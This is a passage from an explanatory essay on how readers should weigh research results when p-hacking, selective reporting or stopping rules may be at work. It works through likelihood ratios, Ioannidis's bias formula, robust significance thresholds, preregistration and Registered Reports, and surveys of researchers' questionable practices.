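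*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) gives an example in which students' true ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each observed score is ability plus random error of the same size. Colleges admit everyone who scores above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, halfway back to the average, just as if there were no admissions rule. A high-school teacher instead sees a score above 0 for every student, whatever their ability, as if each student resat the test until they passed. For this teacher, a score of 1 predicts an ability of about 0.1.

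Statisticians disagreed about this for some time. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already accounts for all the data and so needs no adjustment for selection. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) reviews the dispute and reports Yekutieli's explanation that Dawid had tacitly assumed the professor's situation.

Even the professor needs the right prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them tiny, and picked out the 932 with the most striking measurements. Bayesian 95 per cent intervals based on the true distribution of effects contained the right value for 95 per cent of those 932. Intervals based on a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally plausible, contained the right value for 95 per cent of all 100,000 effects but only 65 per cent of the selected ones. Someone who reads only the striking results and has no idea how many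 dull ones there were is in the same position as someone using the flat prior. Rasines and Young add that it is often unclear whether a real case resembles the professor's or the teacher's, and recommend making the adjustment to be safe.

How a reader should treat a published result depends largely on how many people were looking for the same effect. She should discount a paper if it is the only one to appear after twenty laboratories test one famous effect. If the laboratories test twenty unrelated effects, she should instead start with a low prior for each.

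### The best of several attempts

Often a researcher makes several attempts to show one effect and reports the attempt that came out best. Suppose he makes k independent attempts. Let f(x) be the probability of getting x on one attempt (strictly, a probability density, since x can take any value), and let F(x) be the probability of getting less than x. For the best result to be x, one attempt must give x and the other k − 1 must fall below it. Any of the k attempts could be the best one, so

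P(best result is x) = k × f(x) × F(x)^(k−1)

Write f₁ and F₁ for the case where the effect is real and f₀ and F₀ for the case where it isn't. The k cancels, and the likelihood ratio is

f₁(x)/f₀(x) × (F₁(x)/F₀(x))^(k−1)

The ratio for a single test is f₁(x)/f₀(x), and the remaining factor is the discount. The discount is always below 1 when a real effect pushes results upwards, because low results are then less common than they would be without an effect.

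Suppose the result is a z-score, which averages 0 if there is no effect and 2.8 under the rival hypothesis that there is one. An average of 2.8 gives a study an 80 per cent chance of significance at the 0.05 level, a common target when researchers plan a sample size. A single test with z = 2, just past the threshold, has a likelihood ratio of 5.4 in favour of an effect.

If z = 2 was the best of five attempts, the other four were all below 2. With no effect, that happens 91 per cent of the time. With the real effect, each attempt has only a 21 per cent chance of falling below 2, and all four do so about 0.2 per cent of the time. Once the reported z = 2 is also included, the likelihood ratio is 0.012, or more than 80 to 1 against the effect. The result counts against the effect because, if the effect were real, the best of five attempts would average about 4.

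Now suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that the researcher ran one test or picked the best of five. She needs the densities for z = 2 in each case:

| | One test | Best of five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.054 | 0.246 | 0.150 |
| Effect with mean z of 2.8 | 0.290 | 0.003 | 0.146 |

The ratio is 0.146/0.150, or about 0.97, so a result that looked like moderately good evidence provides almost none when there is an even chance that it was selected.

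A result of z = 4 needs a much smaller discount. Its ratio is about 1,450 if it was the only test, 980 if there is an even chance that it was the best of five, and 890 if it was certainly the best of five. When the effect is real, four other attempts will all fall below 4 about 61 per cent of the time, so their failure to beat it is only weak evidence against the effect.

The discount depends on how the researcher selects results as well as how many attempts he makes. It is smaller for someone who is prepared to make five attempts but stops at the first significant result than for someone who always makes all five, because the first may have succeeded at once. To get the ratio, we add up the chances of first succeeding on the first attempt, the second, and so on. If he has no limit on attempts, the discount is the probability of significance with no effect divided by the probability with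 an effect, or 0.05/0.80, which reduces the strength of the evidence by a factor of 16.

| What the researcher did | Ratio for z = 2 | Ratio for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5.4 | 1,450 |
| Even chance of one test or the best of five | 0.97 | 980 |
| Best of five | 0.012 | 890 |
| Up to five tests, stopping at the first significant one | 1.5 | 400 |
| As many tests as it took to get a significant one | 0.34 | 91 |

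Under all of these procedures, a z of 2 provides little or no evidence, while a z of 4 still provides strong evidence. A reader who suspects selection but doesn't know what form it took can therefore dismiss most results near the threshold and still believe those far beyond it.

The formula also assumes that a real effect would show up in all five attempts. That is reasonable when a researcher repeats one experiment, but less so when he measures five outcomes and the treatment might affect only one of them. If the rival hypothesis is that exactly one of the five outcomes responds, and nobody knows which, a best z of 2 gives a ratio of about 1.25. Four failures are expected under this hypothesis, so they no longer count heavily against the effect, but there is only one chance in five that the reported outcome is the one that responds.

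Several analyses of one dataset are usually correlated, as Bishop's four measures are, so they give the researcher less chance of finding a favorable result than the same number of new samples would. If all five analyses always agree, the researcher gains nothing by choosing among them, and the reported result needs no discount.

### Learning about the procedure

The reader can also use the densities for z = 2 to calculate the probability that the researcher picked the best of five results. She began by putting this at 50 per cent. If she is sure there is no effect, it rises to 0.246/(0.246 + 0.054), or 82 per cent. If she is sure the effect is real, it falls to 1 per cent, because the best of five attempts would have been higher than 2. If she began with even odds on the effect, it falls to 42 per cent.

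Two readers who disagree about the effect will therefore disagree about the researcher's conduct after reading the same paper, and both can be reasoning correctly. If a telepathy experiment gives a barely significant result, a critic who thinks telepathy is impossible has good reason to suspect unreported attempts, while a believer has equally good reason, given her beliefs, to think the experimenter ran one clean test. Neither can use that conclusion as new evidence about telepathy, because each based it partly on an existing view about telepathy.

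With z = 4, the chance of selection rises to 83 per cent if there is no effect and 75 per cent if there is one, because five attempts are more likely than one to produce a score that high. The reader should now be fairly confident that the researcher selected his result, but she should take only about a third off the likelihood ratio, since the size of the discount is a separate quantity from the probability of p-hacking.

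This reassurance applies only to procedures that seldom produce strong results by chance. A programming error or a contaminated sample might give a very large z-score whether or not the effect is real. A z-score of 4 or more has a likelihood ratio of about 3,600 if luck is the only alternative to a real effect. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that such a fault would have produced the result anyway, the ratio drops to 12. For very strong results, rare procedures like these therefore matter more than common ones. Repeating the analysis does not help if the same fault is still present.

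Selection sometimes leaves no trace in the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers a literature in which the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, so half are negative. Each result is a true effect plus random error, and it is published with probability equal to the posterior probability that its true effect is positive. This filter is severe, but it produces the same t-curve (the distribution of test statistics across a body of papers) as a literature in which every true effect is positive and every study is published. If the true effects and the errors have the same spread, the true effect is negative for a third of the published results. A reader with only the t-curve could not tell the two literatures apart, however many papers she collected. She would need outside knowledge, such as replications or a reason to think that many negative effects exist.

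### A bound that survives correlation

In practice a reader rarely knows how the possible analyses are correlated. A cruder calculation gets round this. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and a researcher calculates a likelihood ratio for each of k analyses, each against a rival that he chose in advance. As with stopping rules, any single ratio has at most a 1/L chance of reaching L. The chance that at least one of them does so cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

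P(best of k ratios ≥ L | no effect) ≤ k/L

If there is no effect, the chance that any one analysis gives a likelihood ratio of at least L is no more than 1/L. A researcher who can choose among 20 analyses will therefore get a ratio of at least 1,000 no more than 2 per cent of the time. This holds even if the analyses are correlated, because adding their separate chances counts any overlap more than once and so can only overstate the total. It also holds if the researcher decides when to stop collecting data, because the 1/L limit already allows for that.

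For the bound to be valid, k has to include every analysis the researcher might have reported, even if he ran only one. In Gelman and Loken's imaginary study of Democrats and Republicans, the test on women counts although the researcher never ran it. If he would also have adjusted the rival hypothesis to fit the data, each version of the rival counts separately. The true k can then be hard to estimate and uncomfortably large.

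The bound is very loose for weak results. If the best of five tests has a ratio of 5.4, the bound on the chance of a misleading success is 93 per cent, but the actual chance is 11 per cent when the tests are independent. A result with a ratio in the thousands can still be strong evidence even if the researcher ran dozens of unreported analyses.

### Bayesian results from selected data

Some advocates of Bayesian statistics have hoped that it would make p-hacking harmless. Uri Simonsohn tested this in *Posterior-Hacking* (2014), using an absurd result from the 2011 project in which he and Simmons simulated false positives. He and his colleagues had reported, with p < 0.05, that listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made undergraduates 1.4 years younger. They got this result by checking the data as it came in, dropping one of the conditions and choosing a convenient control variable.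 When Simonsohn gave the selected result to a Bayesian program, its 95 per cent interval supported rejuvenation about as strongly as the conventional interval did.

He then simulated researchers with no real effect to find. They could add 10 observations to each group of 20, choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition and drop outliers. A researcher who used all four options had a 20.1 per cent chance of getting p < 0.01 and a 20.8 per cent chance of getting a Bayes factor above 3. A Bayes factor above 3 means that the data are more than three times as probable under a rival hypothesis, averaged over a standard spread of effects, as under no effect.

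Extra observations alone had little effect. They raised the chance of p < 0.01 from 1 to 1.7 per cent, and the chance of a Bayes factor above 3 was 1.8 per cent. Most of the 20.8 per cent came from combining extra observations with choices about what to leave out. This is consistent with the argument for ignoring stopping rules, which applies only when the reader has all the data. A Bayes factor of 3 is also a low threshold, since even an honest test of a single fixed rival hypothesis could in principle exceed it by chance up to a third of the time.

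Simonsohn concluded that both schools of statistics need researchers to disclose what they did. He quoted Gelman's Bayesian textbook, which says that a full description of the observed data includes how the values came to be observed.

### Ioannidis's formula

The best-known calculation of this kind predates most of the argument about p-hacking. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published a formula for the probability that a claimed research finding is true, with a term u for bias. He defined u as the proportion of analyses that would not have given a positive finding but end up as one anyway, because of how researchers design, analyse or report them. Let R be the number of true relationships in a field for every false one that researchers test, α the significance level and 1 − β the power, which is the chance of detecting a true relationship. Then

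P(true | claimed) = (1 − β + uβ)R / [(1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α)]

The researcher runs an honest test with probability 1 − u and otherwise uses a procedure that yields a positive finding whatever the data. If the relationship is real, he reports a positive finding with probability (1 − u)(1 − β) + u, which equals 1 − β + uβ. If it isn't, he reports one with probability (1 − u)α + u.

One of his cases is an exploratory epidemiological study with good power, for which he assumed R = 1/10, power of 80 per cent and u = 0.3. Of 1,100 such studies, 100 would test a real relationship. Without bias, the studies would produce 80 true claims and 50 false ones, so 62 per cent of the claims would be true. Bias turns 6 of the 20 missed relationships and 285 of the 950 correct negatives into claims as well. That makes 421 claims, of which 86, or 20 per cent, are true.

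In this example, bias lowers the likelihood ratio of a claim from 16 to about 2.6. With u at 0.3, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even with perfect power, because a false relationship leads to a claim at least 30 per cent of the time. That ceiling exists partly because the formula treats every significant finding alike, so a z of 2 and a z of 6 get the same discount. The calculation suits someone who has only a count of positive findings. A reader who has the actual z-score is better off using it, unless she thinks the bias could have produced any z-score.

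Ioannidis chose 0.3 as a plausible value for that type of study, and nobody measured it. The answer depends heavily on this value. At u = 0.1, the same calculation gives 36 per cent.

### Thresholds that allow for p-hacking

If a journal demanded stronger results to keep false positives at 5 per cent, researchers would respond by trying harder to get them. In *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2026) look for a threshold that still keeps false positives at that level after researchers have responded.

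They set out the model in an earlier version, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2022). A researcher collects a sample and tests it. If the result isn't significant, she collects a new sample and tries again, until she succeeds or something stops her, such as a lost grant, a tenure decision or a rival's paper. Let γ be the chance that she completes any given attempt before that happens. If there is no effect and the nominal significance level is α, her actual chance of reporting a false positive is

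α / (1 − (1 − α)γ)

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.8 this comes to 21 per cent. She makes 4.2 attempts on average, so the obvious correction is to divide 5 per cent by 4.2. But a stricter threshold leads her to make more attempts, and the false-positive rate ends up at 5.7 per cent. To bring it down to exactly 5 per cent, the journal has to use a significance level of

α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

which is 0.0104, or about one-fifth of the original.

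McCloskey and Michaillat estimated γ from records of studies that never produced results. Their estimates ranged from 73 to 91 per cent for a set of social-science projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, and from 77 to 86 per cent for medical studies, depending on which unfinished studies they counted. Their rule of thumb is to use the ordinary critical value for one-fifth of the significance level. For a two-sided test at 5 per cent, this raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.57. The final version of their paper keeps the one-fifth rule for its medical calibration. The rule also keeps the error rate at or below 5 per cent when the attempts are positively correlated, as they usually are when a researcher adds data to an existing sample or tries related specifications (complete sets of analysis choices).

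The estimate of γ depends on the assumption that outside events, not disappointing results, ended the unfinished studies. McCloskey and Michaillat defend this by arguing that an unwritten study doesn't help anyone's career, so a researcher would rather write up a null result than abandon it. But researchers who expect journals to reject null results may prefer to abandon the study. If some did, then fewer studies ended for outside reasons, so γ is higher and the threshold should be too.

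Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.57 affects a reader's beliefs more than the size of the increase might suggest. For the same effect with a mean z of 2.8, and a researcher who behaves as the model describes with γ = 0.8, a result that just passes the old threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, while one that just passes the new threshold has a ratio of about 8.

### Doing without probabilities for procedures

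All these calculations require an estimate of how probable each procedure was, or at least of how many attempts there might have been. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, consider a Bayesian model that covers every possible analysis choice, but advise against it because researchers seldom have the prior information it requires. They would have to make many more choices to specify the model, and each would be another opportunity for hacking.

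Coker and colleagues propose calculating a hacking interval. The analyst defines a set of reasonable analyses, either by listing the permitted choices or by admitting any model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. She then calculates the smallest and largest answers those analyses can give. If both ends of the interval support the conclusion, it doesn't matter which of the analyses the researcher preferred or why. They also suggest that if the interval is wide but the published estimates in a literature all lie close together, the researchers may share a bias.

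A reader needs the data to calculate such an interval, and people will argue about which analyses are reasonable. The interval also can't account for studies or outcomes that the researcher never released. A wide interval may be unduly discouraging, because its ends could come from analyses that hardly anyone would choose. But where the data are public and the worry is about how the researcher chose the specification, a reader can calculate an interval that critics can check instead of guessing about the researcher's conduct.

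### What silence is worth

In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published an argument about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but don't have to. It applies equally to researchers. Suppose everyone knows that a researcher has tested a method and has a score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely. He can publish the score or withhold it, but he can't fake it.

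If readers give a silent researcher the average score of 5.5, anyone with a 6 or more will publish. Readers will then infer that silence means a score of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so researchers with a 4 or a 5 will publish too. The average for silence falls to 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. Eventually only a researcher with a score of 1 has nothing to gain from publishing. A sceptical reader should therefore assume the worst about anything an author withholds, and if all readers do so, authors will withhold almost nothing.

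Scientific journals don't work like this. One reason is that readers don't know whether the researcher had a result to report. Suppose there is an even chance that he never tested the method, and that he can't prove he didn't. Readers then can't treat silence as a score of 1, because silent researchers often have no result to report. The process stops early. Researchers who scored 5 or more publish, while those who scored 4 or less stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from researchers who never ran the test. Readers therefore treat silence as a score of about 4.6, which is correct on average but too high for those who are hiding a result.

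Assuming the worst is therefore reasonable only when the reader knows that the result exists. If a trial's protocol names a main outcome and the paper omits it, she can infer that it probably came out badly. She can infer much less from the absence of an optional check that the authors may never have thought of. She also has to notice the omission, which is easy to miss in a paper full of other results.

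Public registration of studies moves cases from the doubtful category to the clear one. Andrews and Kasy point out that when readers know an unpublished study exists, the fact that it was not published has its own likelihood, 1 − P(a study gets published | θ). Suppose five laboratories register the same experiment, and each publishes its result only if it is significant. A laboratory will publish nothing 20 per cent of the time if the effect has a mean z of 2.8, and 95 per cent of the time if there is no effect. Each laboratory that publishes nothing therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 0.21. If one laboratory publishes a z of 4 and the other four publish nothing, the ratio falls from 1,450 to about 2.9.

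That discount is much larger than the one for the best of five, which left a ratio of 890. A reader who knows only that z = 4 was the best result can infer that the other four were below 4. If she knows instead that four registered laboratories reported nothing, she can infer that none of them reached significance, which is very unlikely if the effect is real.

But studies also disappear for reasons unrelated to their results. If a fifth of them do, which is within the range McCloskey and Michaillat found for unfinished studies, the four unreported studies are weaker evidence against the hypothesis, and the ratio is about 29.

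## What the experimenter's beliefs and predictions add

The discounts calculated so far depend on what a researcher did and would have done, not on what he hoped to find. Yet most readers want to know whether a drug's manufacturer paid for the trial, or whether a psychologist has spent 20 years defending the theory she is testing. If they don't know the procedure, they have good reason to ask, because a researcher's motives are evidence about which procedure he followed.

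In the earlier example, a z of 2 had a likelihood ratio of 5.4 if it came from a single test and 0.012 if it was the best of five. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a disinterested researcher picked the best of five, and a 50 per cent chance that a researcher whose career depends on the effect did so. The ratio is then 3.6 for the first researcher and 0.97 for the second. If both release complete records showing that they ran only one test, the ratio becomes 5.4 for both.

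In the language of probability, the procedure screens off the motive:

P(report | H, procedure, motive) = P(report | H, procedure)

A motive can change the report only by changing what the researcher does. A reader who knows what the researcher did, and would have done, therefore learns nothing more about H from his motive. Jaynes's second researcher had staked his reputation on the treatment, but that doesn't change the evidence for a reader who knows his rule and has all his data.

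The equation holds only if the procedure includes every way the experimenter's hopes can affect the results. A doctor who wants a treatment to work may count a borderline patient as recovered, and a programmer may look for bugs only when the results are disappointing, but neither would appear in a list of analyses. Blinding the doctor to who received the treatment removes the first problem, and a reader who knows the blinding worked can ignore the doctor's hopes when interpreting the recovery figures.

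### When the choice of procedure is informative

Motive still matters if it reflects something the researcher knows and the reader doesn't. Fletcher's definition of a noninformative stopping rule excludes such cases. A rule is indirectly informative when the researcher's choice of it is correlated with the truth about θ, even if the decision to stop depends only on the data.

Berger and Wolpert described an experimenter who chooses a persistent stopping rule because he thinks the true effect might be zero. A reader who suspects this motive might start assigning some prior probability to an effect of exactly zero.

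Jaynes's example can show how large such an adjustment is. Suppose each researcher informally treated ten patients before planning his trial and never reported the results. If seven or more recovered, he felt confident and fixed the trial at 100 patients; otherwise, he planned to run it until the results looked good. The chance of seven or more recoveries is 65 per cent if the true cure rate is 70 per cent, and 38 per cent if it is 60 per cent.

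| Plan | Probability if cure rate is 70% | Probability if cure rate is 60% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 patients | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.70 |
| Continue until results look good | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The 70 cures in 100 patients still have a ratio of 8.7 under either plan. Multiplying this by the ratio for the plan gives about 15 for the researcher who fixed his sample and 4.9 for the one who didn't. If the hopeful researcher then reveals that six of his ten informal patients recovered, the reader can use that result directly (a ratio of 0.80), and his choice of plan adds no further evidence.

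The adjustment could also go the other way. As Fletcher recounts, Mayo and Kruse asked why a reader should treat a persistent experimenter as a deceiver, when he may persist because he knows the effect is real and wants to convince others. If researchers chose the open-ended plan only after seven or more recoveries, the two ratios in the table would swap. A reader who thought both explanations equally likely would get a ratio of 1 for either plan. So she can't learn anything from the choice of rule without knowing something about why researchers make it.

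The philosopher Katie Steele proposed in 2013 that this kind of private knowledge explains why people feel that stopping rules matter. On her account, they associate persistent sampling with a shady experimenter and wrongly extend the suspicion to cases where the choice of rule reveals nothing. Fletcher replies that an earnest, hopeful experimenter can also use unreliable methods. This reply repeats the error-statistical objection, so it will not persuade a Bayesian who has already rejected that objection.

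### Does it matter who predicted the data?

Researchers also reveal what they know by making predictions. Philosophers distinguish prediction from accommodation, which means constructing a hypothesis to fit existing data. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly if it predicted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

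Accommodated data can strongly support a hypothesis. Mayo's example is a teacher who averages her students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and proposes that the class mean is the number she calculated. She built the hypothesis from the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. According to *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, most defenders of prediction now accept that accommodation provides some support and claim only that prediction provides more.

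A single case can test their arguments. A drug trial records 20 independent blood measurements. A reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the drug affects one of them, with each equally likely, and a 90 per cent chance that it affects none. The hypothesis that it affects iron has a prior of 0.5 per cent. Penny proposes this hypothesis before the trial, and Annie proposes it after seeing every result. (The names come from an example by Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober.) The trial gives a z of 3 for iron and about 0 for everything else, and the reader sees all 20 results. If a real effect has a mean z of 2.8, as before, the likelihood ratio for iron against no effect is 88 and the posterior is 33 per cent.

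John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference when someone first proposed a hypothesis. In 1921 he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. If Penny picked iron at random, her hypothesis and Annie's both have a posterior of 33 per cent. If Penny had a biochemical argument that raises the prior for iron to 5 per cent, while the prior for no effect stays at 90 per cent, the posterior is 83 per cent. But the argument supports Annie's hypothesis equally, because it is the same hypothesis. Paul Horwich also denied, in 1982, that timing matters in itself.

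Keynes's answer works if the reader knows Penny's reasons, and Patrick Maher's argument, first published in 1988, applies when the reader doesn't. Maher imagined one person who predicts 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right, and another who watches the first 99 tosses, recites them and adds a guess about the hundredth. The 99 tosses have no visible pattern. Nearly everyone would trust the predictor more about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so it is far more likely that the predictor has a reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is.

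The same reasoning applies to Penny. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Penny knows enough to name the right measurement if the drug affects one, and that otherwise she is guessing. Penny will name iron 24 per cent of the time if the drug affects iron and 5 per cent of the time if it does nothing. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4.8, so it raises the probability that the drug affects iron from 0.5 to 2.4 per cent before the trial begins. The trial then raises it to 70 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a reader who has heard only from Annie. The probability that Penny knows enough to name the right measurement also rises, from 20 to 64 per cent.

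The trial's likelihood ratio is 88 in both cases. The difference comes from Penny's choice of iron, which is informative in the same way as a choice of stopping rule. Annie would have named whichever measurement stood out, so her choice adds no information beyond the results. A reader who has heard from both women assigns the iron hypothesis a single probability, 70 per cent, whichever woman she attributes it to.

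Marc Lange altered Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The predictor then has little or no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that Maher never identified a scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Worrall thinks it matters whether the theorist needed the data to construct the theory, not whether the theorist had seen them.

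Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If Penny's hypothesis fits the data, one explanation is that her way of choosing hypotheses aims reliably at the truth. Annie's success needs no such explanation, since she chose her hypothesis to fit the data. White adds that some of this advantage would remain even for a reader who knew everything Penny knew. That reader could follow every step of Penny's biochemical argument and still be unsure how far to trust such arguments, and the result for iron would be evidence that they work. This is true, but the result then supports the argument rather than Penny. The argument would gain the same support if Annie found it after the trial in an old textbook, whose author could not have fitted it to the result.

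Hitchcock and Sober (2004) are concerned with overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to a set of data that it also fits the random errors. They use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A curve with five more parameters than a straight line must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than 5 to be worth choosing. A reader who can calculate the scores doesn't need to know how anyone arrived at the curve. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it makes no difference how each of them arrived at it. Knowing the history helps when the reader can't see the theories or how they were constructed, because a successful prediction is then evidence against overfitting.

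In the drug trial, Annie's freedom to choose among 20 measurements acts like an adjustable parameter, and the prior of 0.5 per cent already accounts for it. But if her paper mentions only iron, a reader might assume that she measured only iron, presumably for a reason, and give it the whole 10 per cent. The posterior would then be 91 per cent instead of 33. A reader who knew that Annie proposed the hypothesis after seeing the data would at least have reason to ask what else she had measured.

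Finnur Dellsén has argued that accommodation can be better evidence than prediction in one respect, because someone who has made no prediction has less reason to manipulate or fabricate the data. If Penny publicly predicts iron and then runs the laboratory, a reader has to consider whether she might tamper with the data to be proved right. Blinding, or an independent laboratory, would let the reader use the information in Penny's prediction without this worry.

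### What preregistration tells a reader

Researchers preregister a study by posting its hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect the data. A reader can then check whether a researcher was in Penny's position or Annie's. A detailed plan also gives the stopping rule and the test the researcher planned to treat as decisive, so he can't easily present the best of five outcomes as the only one.

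Preregistration does not show that the hypothesis was plausible, since Penny could have registered a guess drawn from the hat. It also does not show that the measurements were sound or that the researcher would have published a disappointing result. A vague plan may not restrict the researcher much. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, cites a study of preregistrations in which agreement between coders on the number of hypotheses was as low as 14 per cent.

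Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, and only 15 fully followed their registered details. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 134 preregistered papers in sports science that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them (69 per cent), the registration contained either a different hypothesis or none. A changed hypothesis is more serious than a missing one because it suggests that the author may have revised it to suit the data, whereas a registration without a hypothesis may still fix the methods and the analysis.

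A departure from the registered plan may also be innocent, as when equipment fails or too few patients enrol. Readers can usually ignore it if the paper reports both the planned analysis and the new one, and the two agree. If the planned analysis is missing, it probably gave a less favourable result, but readers will notice the omission only if they compare the paper with the registration.

### Registered Reports

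In a Registered Report, reviewers make that comparison. They assess the research question and methods before any data exist, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. In the notation used earlier for publication bias, the probability of publication p(x) is therefore the same for every result x. Authors may make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but can add unplanned analyses afterwards. *Practical routes to preregistration* dates the format to 2013, at the journal *Cortex*, and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it.

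Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. They suggest that a plausible cause of the gap is less publication bias in Registered Reports, less inflation of false-positive rates, or both.

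The 96 per cent rate is hard to believe as a record of honest tests. Even if every hypothesis had been true, tests with 80 per cent power would have supported only about 80 per cent of them. Such tests would produce a rate of 44 per cent if about half the hypotheses were true. If half the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were false, at least 92 per cent of the false ones must have been reported as supported. The bare statement that a paper's results supported its hypothesis would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09, compared with 16 for an honest test with 80 per cent power, so a reader would have to rely on the strength of the result.

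A rival explanation is that the two kinds of paper test different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers choose which studies to submit as Registered Reports, and guaranteed publication is most valuable to someone who expects a null result or wants to recheck a doubtful finding. If they choose on that basis, a smaller share of the hypotheses in Registered Reports would be true. This could account for much of the difference between 80 and 44 per cent. It could not explain why the ordinary papers exceeded 80 per cent, because studies with 80 per cent power would give positive results only about 80 per cent of the time even if every hypothesis were true.

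Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers by topic or journal. O’Mahony matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period that were as similar as possible in topic and design. On average, the Registered Reports fully or partly supported 46 per cent of their hypotheses, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary papers. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but matching may not be the reason, because O’Mahony also counted every hypothesis in each paper instead of only the first. Papers on the same topic can still test hypotheses that differ greatly in plausibility.

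The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and matched ordinary papers. They rated the two groups similarly for importance and for the novelty of the question. That counts against the idea that Registered Reports are mostly about dull questions, but a novel hypothesis can still be unlikely.

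Parapsychology allows a comparison between more similar hypotheses, since nearly all assert some psychic ability. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, used a University of Edinburgh registry whose administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and do not let researchers withdraw or alter it once testing has begun. Researchers found support for 16 of 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals with a similar mix of topics. The 16 per cent still exceeds the 5 per cent expected by chance alone, but Wiseman and Watt warn that these studies may have other flaws, such as poor randomisation. Researchers had also not yet returned results for eight registered studies and had discontinued another five.

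Preregistration without this scrutiny seems to make less difference. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies and did not find a lower proportion of positive results in the preregistered ones. In sport and exercise science, Bennett and colleagues found a small difference, but *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (2026) found that Registered Reports were significantly less likely than ordinary articles to support their hypotheses.

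| Comparison | Type of registration | Supported, registered | Supported, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Report | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Registered Report | 46% | 78% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Reviewed registry | 16% | 47% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 46% | 57% |
| *Preregistration in practice* | Mostly ordinary preregistration | about 68% | about 68% |

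The rows do not all use the same measure. For example, Bennett and colleagues counted only papers whose results fully supported their hypotheses, while O'Mahony included partial support. Still, the pattern fits the idea that registration works mainly by letting someone else hold researchers to their plans. If registered studies had lower rates only because cautious researchers choose to register, ordinary preregistration should show a large difference too, unless the most cautious researchers also prefer the stricter formats.

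None of these comparisons can rule out that possibility, because researchers chose whether to register. *NSF Science of Science Proposal Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022) sets out a plan for a trial that would remove this choice by assigning studies to a format at random.

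## What surveys and large collections of papers reveal about procedures

Most papers have no registered plan, so readers can't compare what the researchers did with what they intended. Readers can still estimate how common each procedure is in the field and use that as a prior. Surveys of researchers about their own habits provide one estimate. Large collections of published results provide another, because some procedures leave a recognisable pattern in the test statistics.

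### Asking the researchers

In the best-known survey, which appeared in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. They received 2,155 responses, a rate of 36 per cent, and a third of the respondents did not finish. The answers were anonymous. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised one group that they would give more to charity the more truthful its answers were, as judged by a published scoring formula. That group gave these answers for seven of the practices:

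| Practice | Admitted doing it at least once |
|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 66.5% |
| Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this affected the results | 43.4% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 35.0% |
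| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% |

In the group without the incentive, 27 per cent admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction, and 0.6 per cent admitted to falsifying data. The incentive made little difference to admission rates for the practices that respondents thought most defensible. People who admitted to a practice usually thought it was defensible, rating it 1.7 on average on a scale from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). These figures come from American psychologists surveyed before any journal offered Registered Reports, and habits may have changed since.

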